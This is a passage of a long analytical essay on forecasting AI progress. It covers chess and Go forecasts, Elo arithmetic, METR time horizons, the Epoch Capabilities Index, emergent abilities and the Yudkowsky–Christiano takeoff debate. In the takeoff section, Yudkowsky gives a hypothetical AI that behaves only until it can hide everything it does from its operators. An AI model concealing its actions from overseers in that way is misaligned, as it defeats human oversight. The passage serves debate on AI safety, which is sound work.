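The four extrapolations missed by one to five years, while many individual judgments missed by more than ten. Part of the difference comes from timing, because a forecast made long in advance can miss by more years. Simon expected a wait of ten years and it took forty, four times as long. The Deep Thought team expected two years and it took seven, 3.5 times as long. Levy's and Yamashita's extrapolations were close in proportion as well as in years. Levy's predicted eight years and it took eleven, and Yamashita's predicted four and it took five.

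Levy forecast the same event in chess both by extending a trend line and by his own judgment, so differences in expertise don't affect the comparison. The trend line missed by three years. His own guess missed by 17, although he made it three years later and with more information. The median forecast in a survey of 43 experts was as close as the trend line. These results are some reason to prefer a trend line to one expert's opinion, but no reason to prefer it to the median of the survey.

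Levy's trend line for chess worked because faster computers reliably made chess programs stronger, and computers kept getting faster. For Go, he instead identified something that programs of the time could not do and assumed that programmers would have to solve that problem before machines could win, as Hyatt had done for chess. IBM beat Kasparov with faster search and added knowledge, and DeepMind let its networks learn what the experts could not explain. Levy attributes his error to not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, would decide to work on Go. A trend line through earlier programs would not have revealed that decision either.

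Hsu's date deserves less credit than the table suggests, because he calculated when one kind of machine would be strong enough and a different kind won. He was right about the date despite being wrong about how it would happen, but one case is not enough to tell whether this was more than luck.

Which method was more accurate also depends on which event counts. Whitley took the survey question to be about when a computer would have a higher rating than the champion, which AI Impacts dates to 2006. By that standard, the survey's mean of 2005 was one year early and Levy's extrapolation was 12 years early, so the experts were much more accurate.

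Selective memory probably makes the surviving forecasts look better, or more absurd, than forecasts usually were. Levy remembered his trend line as exactly right, though it had narrowly missed. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports Simon's admission that he was off by a factor of four, but describes his prediction as a win over "a grand master", which a computer first achieved in a tournament 31 years after he made it. People had reason to repeat The New York Times' forecast of a hundred years because it was so wrong, and Yamashita's forecast of four years because it was nearly right. Other people may have drawn trend lines that pointed to the wrong decade, and nobody would have had much reason to remember them.

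## Why steady gains in strength can produce sudden victories

Chess programs' ratings rose fairly steadily for decades, yet the champion's defeat seemed sudden to many people. This is partly because people follow the results of games and matches, which do not improve steadily when ratings do.

### From ratings to results

Extra rating points hardly change a program's expected score when it is far behind or far ahead of its opponent. They matter most when the two are level, so expected score plotted against rating lead forms an S-curve. Under the Elo formula, a program's expected score is 10% when it trails by about 382 points and 90% when it leads by the same amount. Gaining the roughly 763 points between them takes about 19 years at 40 points a year, but less than two years at 400.

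A program that starts 800 rating points behind the champion and gains 40 points every year would draw level after twenty years. Its expected score would rise by a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, but by almost six percentage points in the year after it drew level. Someone who watched only the results would see many years of near-certain defeat and then a rapid change, although the program improved at the same rate throughout.

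The shift from losing to winning is more sudden in a long match than in a single game, because a match combines many games into one result. In a 25-game match with no draws, if a program's chance of winning each game rises from 40% to 60%, a gain of about 140 rating points, its chance of winning the match rises from 15% to 85%.

| Rating lead | Expected score in one game | Chance of winning a 25-game match |
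|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9% | Almost 0% |
| −200 | 24% | 0.2% |
| −100 | 36% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 93% |
| 200 | 76% | 99.8% |
| 400 | 91% | Almost 100% |

A program needs to gain only about 177 points to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning such a match, which takes less than four and a half years at 40 points a year. Draws make the change even sharper because they reduce the influence of luck. If the players draw half their games, the same rise in expected score from 40% to 60% lifts the program's chance of winning the match outright from about 5% to 91%. The effect is weaker in short matches. Over six games, the length of Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov, the same rise would lift the chance of an outright win only from 18% to 54% if no games were drawn.

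### Tasks with many steps

Long tasks can turn gradual improvement into sudden success in much the same way. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, then the chance of completing it is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A worker who is 90% reliable on each step almost never finishes, and one who is 99% reliable usually does. Fogelson and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate how long a task can be if the worker is to complete it with probability q. If ε is the chance of failing a step, the number of steps is

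n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

A task has a 50% chance of success at about 7 steps when 10% of steps fail, 69 steps when 1% fail and 693 steps when 0.1% fail. This relationship could explain the growth in AI models' time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the error per step falls by the same proportion every year, the time horizon grows exponentially.

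Success may rise suddenly as the error rate falls, but the error rate itself may fall slowly. Fogelson and colleagues use a scaling law for language models to estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, cutting it from 10% to 1% would take about three million times as much. Developers would need many years to increase compute that far, unless better methods also reduced the error.

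The formula also assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody can repair a mistake. If a worker who is 90% reliable per step learns to catch and correct half of their errors, their reliability rises to 95%, and they become about fifteen times as likely to finish 50 steps. Learning to check one's work could therefore bring a sudden gain on long tasks. But if one step is much harder than the other 49, success depends almost entirely on that step, and the length of the task doesn't amplify gains in reliability.

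### Bounded and unbounded measures

A win rate cannot exceed 100%, but the strength γ that underlies the Elo scale has no upper limit, at least in a game without draws. Fogelson and colleagues show that this difference determines whether a developer who spends more stays ahead.

If two developers' compute grows exponentially, but one's grows faster, the gap between them on any bounded measure eventually shrinks to nothing because both approach the same ceiling. On an unbounded measure, the gap persists or grows unless the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Game ratings typically rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, which is fast enough for the gap to keep growing.

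For example, suppose two chess programs both start 400 points below the champion and gain 200 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Compute doubles every year for the first program and quadruples every year for the second.

| Years | Rating gap between the programs | First program's score against the champion | Second program's score against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% | 9% |
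| 5 | 301 | 36% | 76% |
| 10 | 602 | 76% | 99% |
| 20 | 1,204 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The second program's rating lead grows every year, but its advantage in results against the champion shrinks from about 40 percentage points after five years to one point after twenty. The cheaper program is eventually good enough to beat the champion, which is why a budget phone can now do it, but winning a tournament between programs still takes the stronger one.

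The same ability can have both kinds of measure. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so the best possible result is 100%. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, which has no obvious limit. Steady progress would seem to be leveling off to the first engineer and accelerating to the second.

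Some rewards depend only on who is ahead. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best, and a chess title works the same way. A tiny improvement can then move the entire prize from one competitor to another.

A sudden change in a bounded measure is therefore weak evidence that the underlying progress has sped up. The change can still matter a great deal to the people it affects, such as a champion who loses the title to a challenger that improved gradually.

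### How wide is the human range?

How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability also depends on how wide that range is. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom hold that the difference between an ordinary person and a genius is small on an absolute scale. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) summarizes and then disputes the argument that because human brains all have nearly the same design, the range must be narrow, and AI will probably cross it "in a blink".

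*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates what a narrow range of human intelligence would mean. If AI matched a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that the width of this range matters for safety because it determines how much time passes between AI useful enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human existence.

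Grace and others at AI Impacts studied how long machines took to cross the range of human skill. In chess and Go, it took decades. Grace found the same for checkers in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, as did Korzekwa (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, about a video game in which players command armies in real time. Image classification, which AI Impacts (2020) also examined, is the contrasting case.

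| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Beginner | Above the best human | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner | Above the best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Strong professional | About 21 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The starting dates are often uncertain. For StarCraft, Korzekwa relied on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. Most of the well-documented cases are also board games, so other skills could behave differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds the quiz show Jeopardy!, where programs took two or three years to go from matching a weaker champion to beating the best, but nobody knows how long the earlier progress would have taken.

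Human brains are very similar, yet chess programs took a long time to climb through the range of human ability. To explain this, AI Impacts points to harmful mutations, which arise in every generation and which natural selection removes only gradually. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to design. In the same way, a small difference between two brains can cause a large difference in ability, but it is little evidence of how much work an engineer would need to get from one level to the other. This weakens the argument that AI should cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. It does not prove that the crossing must be slow, and AI Impacts accepts that variation among people supports few conclusions about AI either way.

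### Training and talent

One objection to the histories is that the human range they measure mostly reflects differences in training. Someone who learned chess last week plays like a beginner because of inexperience, whatever their talent. The range would be much narrower among people with equal training. AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence may differ from board games for this reason.

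The earlier figures allow a rough correction for training. Average chess players are rated about 1500, so suppose that all 700 points between them and a beginner come from practice. That leaves 1,382 points to Carlsen's record, or about 26 years of progress at the Swedish list's average rate. Some of that remaining gap also comes from training, so 26 years is too long for talent alone. In Go, suppose that professional training would bring nearly everyone within ten ranks of the best player. At 0.7 ranks a year, programs would have needed 14 years to cover that distance. On these assumptions, training accounts for a large part of the time programs took to cross the human range, but crossing the rest would still take years.

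The apparent width of the range of human ability also depends on the unit. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. The psychologist David Wechsler compared people on abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed, and often found that the highest value was only two or three times the lowest. Neither ratio measures how hard it is to improve a machine from the bottom of the human range to the top.

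Compute is a better unit for that purpose, and by that measure the upper part of the chess range can be quite narrow. In Hippke's tests, Stockfish 8 rose from 1903 points to Kasparov's level with about 20 times as much search. Even if self-play exaggerated the gain, a developer with a program that good could go from club player to champion by using a larger computer. Most of the decades in Grace's history of chess went into creating such programs and the machines to run them. Yudkowsky's narrow range may therefore apply to a fixed method but not to the whole history of a field.

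Machines can also remain in the human range because their abilities are uneven. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* suggests that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall performance stays within the human range for years. The essay argues that this is probably not the full explanation, since it would be a coincidence if strengths and weaknesses balanced out at the human level so often.

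Yudkowsky has since accepted, in a discussion of language models, that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming foolish to seeming brilliant. This doesn't settle how far AI could eventually surpass the best humans, which the original comparison with Einstein also addressed.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on AlphaGo

People who agree about the Go record still draw opposite lessons from it. The dispute goes back to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people building on each other's inventions. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself and overtake everyone else very quickly, a possibility the two men called "foom".

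Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that Go supported his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, AI could not make rapid gains because it would need a great deal of accumulated human knowledge and specialized parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, used one neural network instead of AlphaGo's two, and became stronger. Programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years without improving themselves, so rapid gains did not depend on self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen this and had lost money betting against it.

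He also conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate all its own experience. Perhaps the real world contains facts that AI cannot learn so quickly, however fast it computes. He wanted people who rely on this assumption to state it openly and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that a Go program is a single narrow product, and that such products often improve in jumps because one small team can have one good idea. A nation's economy combines so many products that no single idea moves it much, and he argued that general AI would need abilities about as broad as an economy's. Simple software tools, such as methods for sorting lists, had long outperformed humans, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. As evidence that would change his mind, he asked for a systematic data set of software projects showing that some kinds of AI innovation are unusually broad and produce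 unusually uneven gains.

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky for a different reason. In a 2021 discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to work out how large the jump in Go had been. Christiano began by estimating that the best version of AlphaGo was about five years ahead of its nearest competition. He then redid the calculation in rating points:

1. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the best AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.
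2. That is 16 years of progress in about five, which puts it 11 years ahead of schedule.
3. At least two of those years came from using more hardware during play, and games between versions of one program exaggerate gains at the top.

This suggested seven to nine years, but his overall best guess was ten, twice his first estimate. Yudkowsky suspected that people who knew what had happened could always find a measure that made the past look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph he was using predated AlphaGo.

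Christiano accepted that the jump was large but thought it unrepresentative, because few people had worked on Go before DeepMind and a well-funded team could find improvements that others had missed. As a technology becomes more valuable, more people compete to improve it and large jumps become rarer. He described this as the difference between an innovation and an industry, and he thought modern AI was quickly becoming an industry. The game records fit this view, though two games are too few to establish a rule. In chess, which had attracted far more effort than Go, the largest jump on the Swedish list was only about four years of progress.

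Yudkowsky's deeper objection, in a discussion with Christiano, was to the idea that a slightly weaker AI must have only slightly smaller effects. He used the first nuclear reactor as a counterexample. An hour before its chain reaction could sustain itself, the pile of uranium was almost identical but produced little useful power. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators still has reason to behave, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. In both cases, the consequences can change abruptly even if the underlying progress is continuous.

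Christiano and Yudkowsky also struggled to find observations that would settle their disagreement in time. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expected no such four-year doubling, but people would learn who was right only when AI was already transforming the world.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one earlier test, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano said that if it happened, he might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also warned that the test had little to do with extrapolating trends, because hardly anyone had invested in automated theorem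 proving and there was almost no trend to extend.

AI reached the standard in the summer of 2025, and Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky had considered this outcome about twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favor for anyone who takes both forecasts at face value. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) shows how little progress such an event may require. Models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The same models could have earned a different medal on a slightly different set of problems.

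### What determines the length of a crossing

If progress is steady, the length of a crossing is a simple division:

years = width of the range / yearly rate of progress

How long chess programs take to overtake humans depends on which start and end points are used. At a steady gain of 54 rating points a year, programs take about 39 years to go from beginner level to Carlsen's record rating, 14 years to go from scoring 10% against a champion to scoring 90%, and just over three years to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning a 25-game match.

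Strength can rise faster when someone suddenly spends more. AlphaGo gained 987 Elo points from extra hardware, more than the 763 needed to go from a 10% to a 90% expected score, so a company that moves to a much larger machine can make most of that climb in one step. Such steps become harder as budgets grow, which supports Christiano's view of mature industries. Raising spending a thousandfold from $1 million takes $1 billion, but from $10 billion it would take $10 trillion.

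A change of method has no comparable limit. Where there is a hardware overhang, the first users of a better method may gain many years of progress at once. For example, AlphaGo's neural networks made existing graphics processors useful for Go.

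## Whether measured abilities of general AI models have risen steadily

General AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, do many kinds of work and have no single opponent to beat, so they can't be rated as simply as chess programs. The closest substitutes for a chess rating come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research institute. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, and Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. Both measures have risen fairly smoothly, with one clear change of pace in 2024. Scores on single tests, by contrast, have often gone from almost zero to almost perfect within a year or two.

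### METR's time horizon

METR usually gives the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, for a success rate of 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times.
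2. Each model attempts every task six times, and a program checks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

For a task of length t and a model with time horizon h, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the task in place of an opponent. If k stays the same, each doubling of the time horizon is equivalent to a fixed gain in rating.

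A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

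Time horizons have since grown much longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

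From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. Faisal reports that it now doubles every 3.6months, growing tenfold a year. Models went from 5 hours to a 40-hour week, which is three doublings, in at most eleven months. At the older pace, they would have reached about 15 hours in eleven months. The 2026 models were therefore well above the long-run trend, but they continued a faster trend that began in 2024.

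### How exact the time horizon is

METR's longest measurements are its least certain. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. From May it labeled all results above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them.

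The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date at which models reach a given time horizon by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate too.

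Doublings of task length also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. Tasks that take 2 minutes were almost as difficult for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This correction makes the growth in 2026 look more impressive, because that growth took place well above 30 minutes.

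Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

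### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability c and the benchmark's difficulty d:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here s is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the scores it has. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both, just as a rating list compares players who have never met. The scale is arbitrary, like Elo's, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

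The best score rose by about 6 points a year from early 2023. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Using a different method, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found a smaller one in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

The trend was regular within the faster period. Thirteen models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within 2.2 points of the fitted line, which is about two months of progress. The fitted lines for chess and Go had a typical error of nearly five years. The comparison favors the index, because its line covers less than two years and Epoch AI fitted it after the results were known.

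Anyone who extended the trend from before reasoning models would have underestimated later progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174. At the earlier rate, the best score would not have reached 174 until early 2031, more than four years later. A Go forecaster would have made a similar mistake in 2005 by extending the slow progress that preceded Monte Carlo tree search.

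Claude Fable 5.2 is also above the newer trend, by about 6 points, or five months of progress. That is nearly three times the largest earlier deviation, but a single result does not establish a new trend. AI Impacts' standard for a discontinuity is ten years of progress at once, which would require a jump of 140 points. All the models on Epoch AI's list, from the weakest at 54 to Claude Fable 5.2, span only 120 points. In a field this young and fast, a jump could therefore matter a great deal and still fall far short of that standard.

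Small differences in index scores can come from how the scores are calculated. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November its score was 169, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress. In between, Epoch AI changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of recent models by about one point on average.

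The essay *General capability* argues that equal steps on such an index may not be equal steps in ability, because the spacing depends on the statistical model's assumptions. An Elo gap at least corresponds to a definite difference in expected results. The essay adds that the choice of benchmarks depends on the models available. Epoch AI acknowledges that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

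A single overall score also doesn't show how a model's abilities differ between subjects. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics but scored 164 on the version for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

### Whether growth in compute explains the trend

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Their argument has four steps:

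1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.
2. Researchers improve those methods by running experiments, so in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute.
3. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew exponentially at constant rates. This is possible only if the time horizon is a power of effective compute.
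4. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

In symbols, with g for a growth rate,

g(time horizon) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(compute)

The exponent γ is the effect of training compute alone, and λ/β is the rate at which experiments turn into better methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Together, these values imply that the time horizon grows almost 0.9% for each 1% increase in compute.

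Whitfill and colleagues tested step 3 on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. Time horizon rose almost linearly with compute on logarithmic scales, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each family. The trend flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They suggest that the largest models had too little training data for their size, and adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%. They do not consider evidence from only two families decisive.

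They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Models would reach a time horizon of one working month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the slowdown would delay this milestone by seven years.

So far, the growth rate of time horizons has instead almost doubled since the period they studied, but compute growth has not sped up to match. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is half the earlier rate. The comparison is loose, since worldwide capacity serves every kind of use and the theory concerns one company's research. A time horizon of one working month is only about two doublings above GPT-6 Astra's. Those doublings would take seven months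 at the recent pace and fourteen at the old one, so models would reach it in 2027 or early 2028.

The most likely explanation is that reasoning models raised efficiency faster than steady experimentation had. This does not refute the long-run relation, but it means compute alone could not have predicted the growth of 2025 and 2026. The theory also assumes that AI does not speed up AI research. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If that is right, a slowdown in compute could matter less than the formula implies.

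### Tests that models passed in months

Although the index rose linearly, Epoch AI finds that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models approach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

One of the fastest gains was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. The player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher by using fewer actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

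If the test were an opponent with a fixed rating, going from 1% to 79% would require a gain of about 1,030 Elo points, which would take 19 years at the average pace of the Swedish chess list. Over the same eight months, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 159 to 174, or roughly 13 months of progress at the trend rate. The two results are compatible if ARC-AGI-3 scores rise steeply with capability. Epoch AI explains that on such a benchmark, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, and the benchmark saturates quickly.

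The score also depends on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 points more than on the standard one. OpenAI reports 99.9% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, probably also on an adapted setup. A forecaster would have had to specify the setup as well as the score.

AI programs have gained on human experts similarly quickly in forecasting tournaments. The forecasting website Metaculus gives the same questions to professional forecasters and AI bots, then compares a team of professionals with a team of the best bots. Scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question, meaning they gave that outcome a probability about 22% higher on average than the bots did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals led ten bots by 0.26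 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap had already been similarly small that spring.

A tie marks the middle of the period in which machines overtake people. In chess, people still won occasional games for about two years after the drawn matches of 2002 and 2003. The Metaculus questions also change every season, so part of the shift may come from differences in the questions.

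Results from other games are mixed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But in July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test of whether models learn from experience, which used a complex board game that AI could not master. The index did not predict which game AI would master first.

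### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had begun to argue about sudden gains several years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic problems over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations.

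Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in ability to the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size when they scored it by the number of wrong symbols. With enough test questions, even small models did better than chance. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

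Fogelson and colleagues link the argument to the probability of getting every step right in a task with many steps. Language models write in tokens (words or parts of words), and an exact answer needs every token to be right. If the average loss per token is L, a model gets an answer of T tokens right with probability e^(−L × T).

When an answer is ten tokens long, halving the loss per token from 0.4 to 0.2 raises accuracy from 2% to 14%. Halving it twice more, to 0.05, raises accuracy to 61%. Throughout this range, the loss falls smoothly as compute increases.

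This explanation clears up much of the mystery but solves only part of the forecasting problem. Someone who needs correct sums still cares about exact answers, and a smoother measure helps forecasters only if they have it before the jump. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other colleagues found that a model's score on multiple-choice tests depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. Those probabilities are much harder to predict than the loss.

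Later work did predict some jumps in advance:

- OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The report warns that some abilities remained hard to predict.
- Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the published scores of about 100 models. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves, which they could fit using weaker models alone.
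- Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task in question. This made the ability appear at a smaller size, and from the shift they estimated when it would appear without the extra training. At best, the method worked for models with up to four times the compute, about a year's growth for the largest training runs of the time.

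All three methods require that someone has already chosen the ability and built a test for it.

### Chess as played by language models

Language models learned some chess from records of games in their training text, though nobody set out to teach them. In September 2023, users discovered that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played well when given the moves so far in standard notation and left to continue the text. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested it against chess programs and estimated its rating at about 1750, though it made an illegal move in 16% of games. OpenAI's chat models, including the generally more capable GPT-4, did much worse.

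The pattern lasted for more than a year. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against Stockfish at its lowest level. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct won its games, while nearly all the others lost, including larger and more recent models. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a tournament between general models on Kaggle, and Magnus Carlsen guessed its rating at about 1200. On Epoch AI's index, o3 is almost 30 points above the GPT-3.5 models of 2023. Carlsen's guess and Acher's estimate are on different scales, but they give little sign that chess ability had kept pace with general capability.

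Training data probably explains part of the irregularity. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* mentions that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. Including more or better games makes a model stronger at chess, whatever its other abilities.

A model's measured chess skill also depends on the prompt. Training a model for conversation changes how it responds to a bare list of moves. In a second round of tests, Dynomight found that GPT-4o played far better after seeing a few examples and being told to repeat the whole game before choosing a move, so the model already had some of the skill that earlier tests had missed. Reasoning models such as o3 can also find good moves by working through possible lines of play in words.

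These tests, which predate the models of 2026, show that a general index is a poor predictor of a skill that developers neither train for nor measure. In 2024, a 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained only on chess was rated 2299 against other programs, while much larger general models were losing to Stockfish's weakest setting.

### Forecasts that can now be scored

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking its methods. Three recent ones allow at least a preliminary check.

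*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, initially predicted faster progress than occurred. A participant in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The best score rose from about 64% in April to 75% in August, about half the predicted gain. Another participant noted that GPT-5's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes, compared with four hours at the end of the year on the scenario's fastest curve.

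Cotra underestimated how fast time horizons would grow in 2026. In January, she thought the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. Some weeks before the year ended, METR measured GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at a working week, or about 40 hours, which matches the top of her range.

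| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best SWE-bench score in August 2025 | April 2025 | 85% | 75% |
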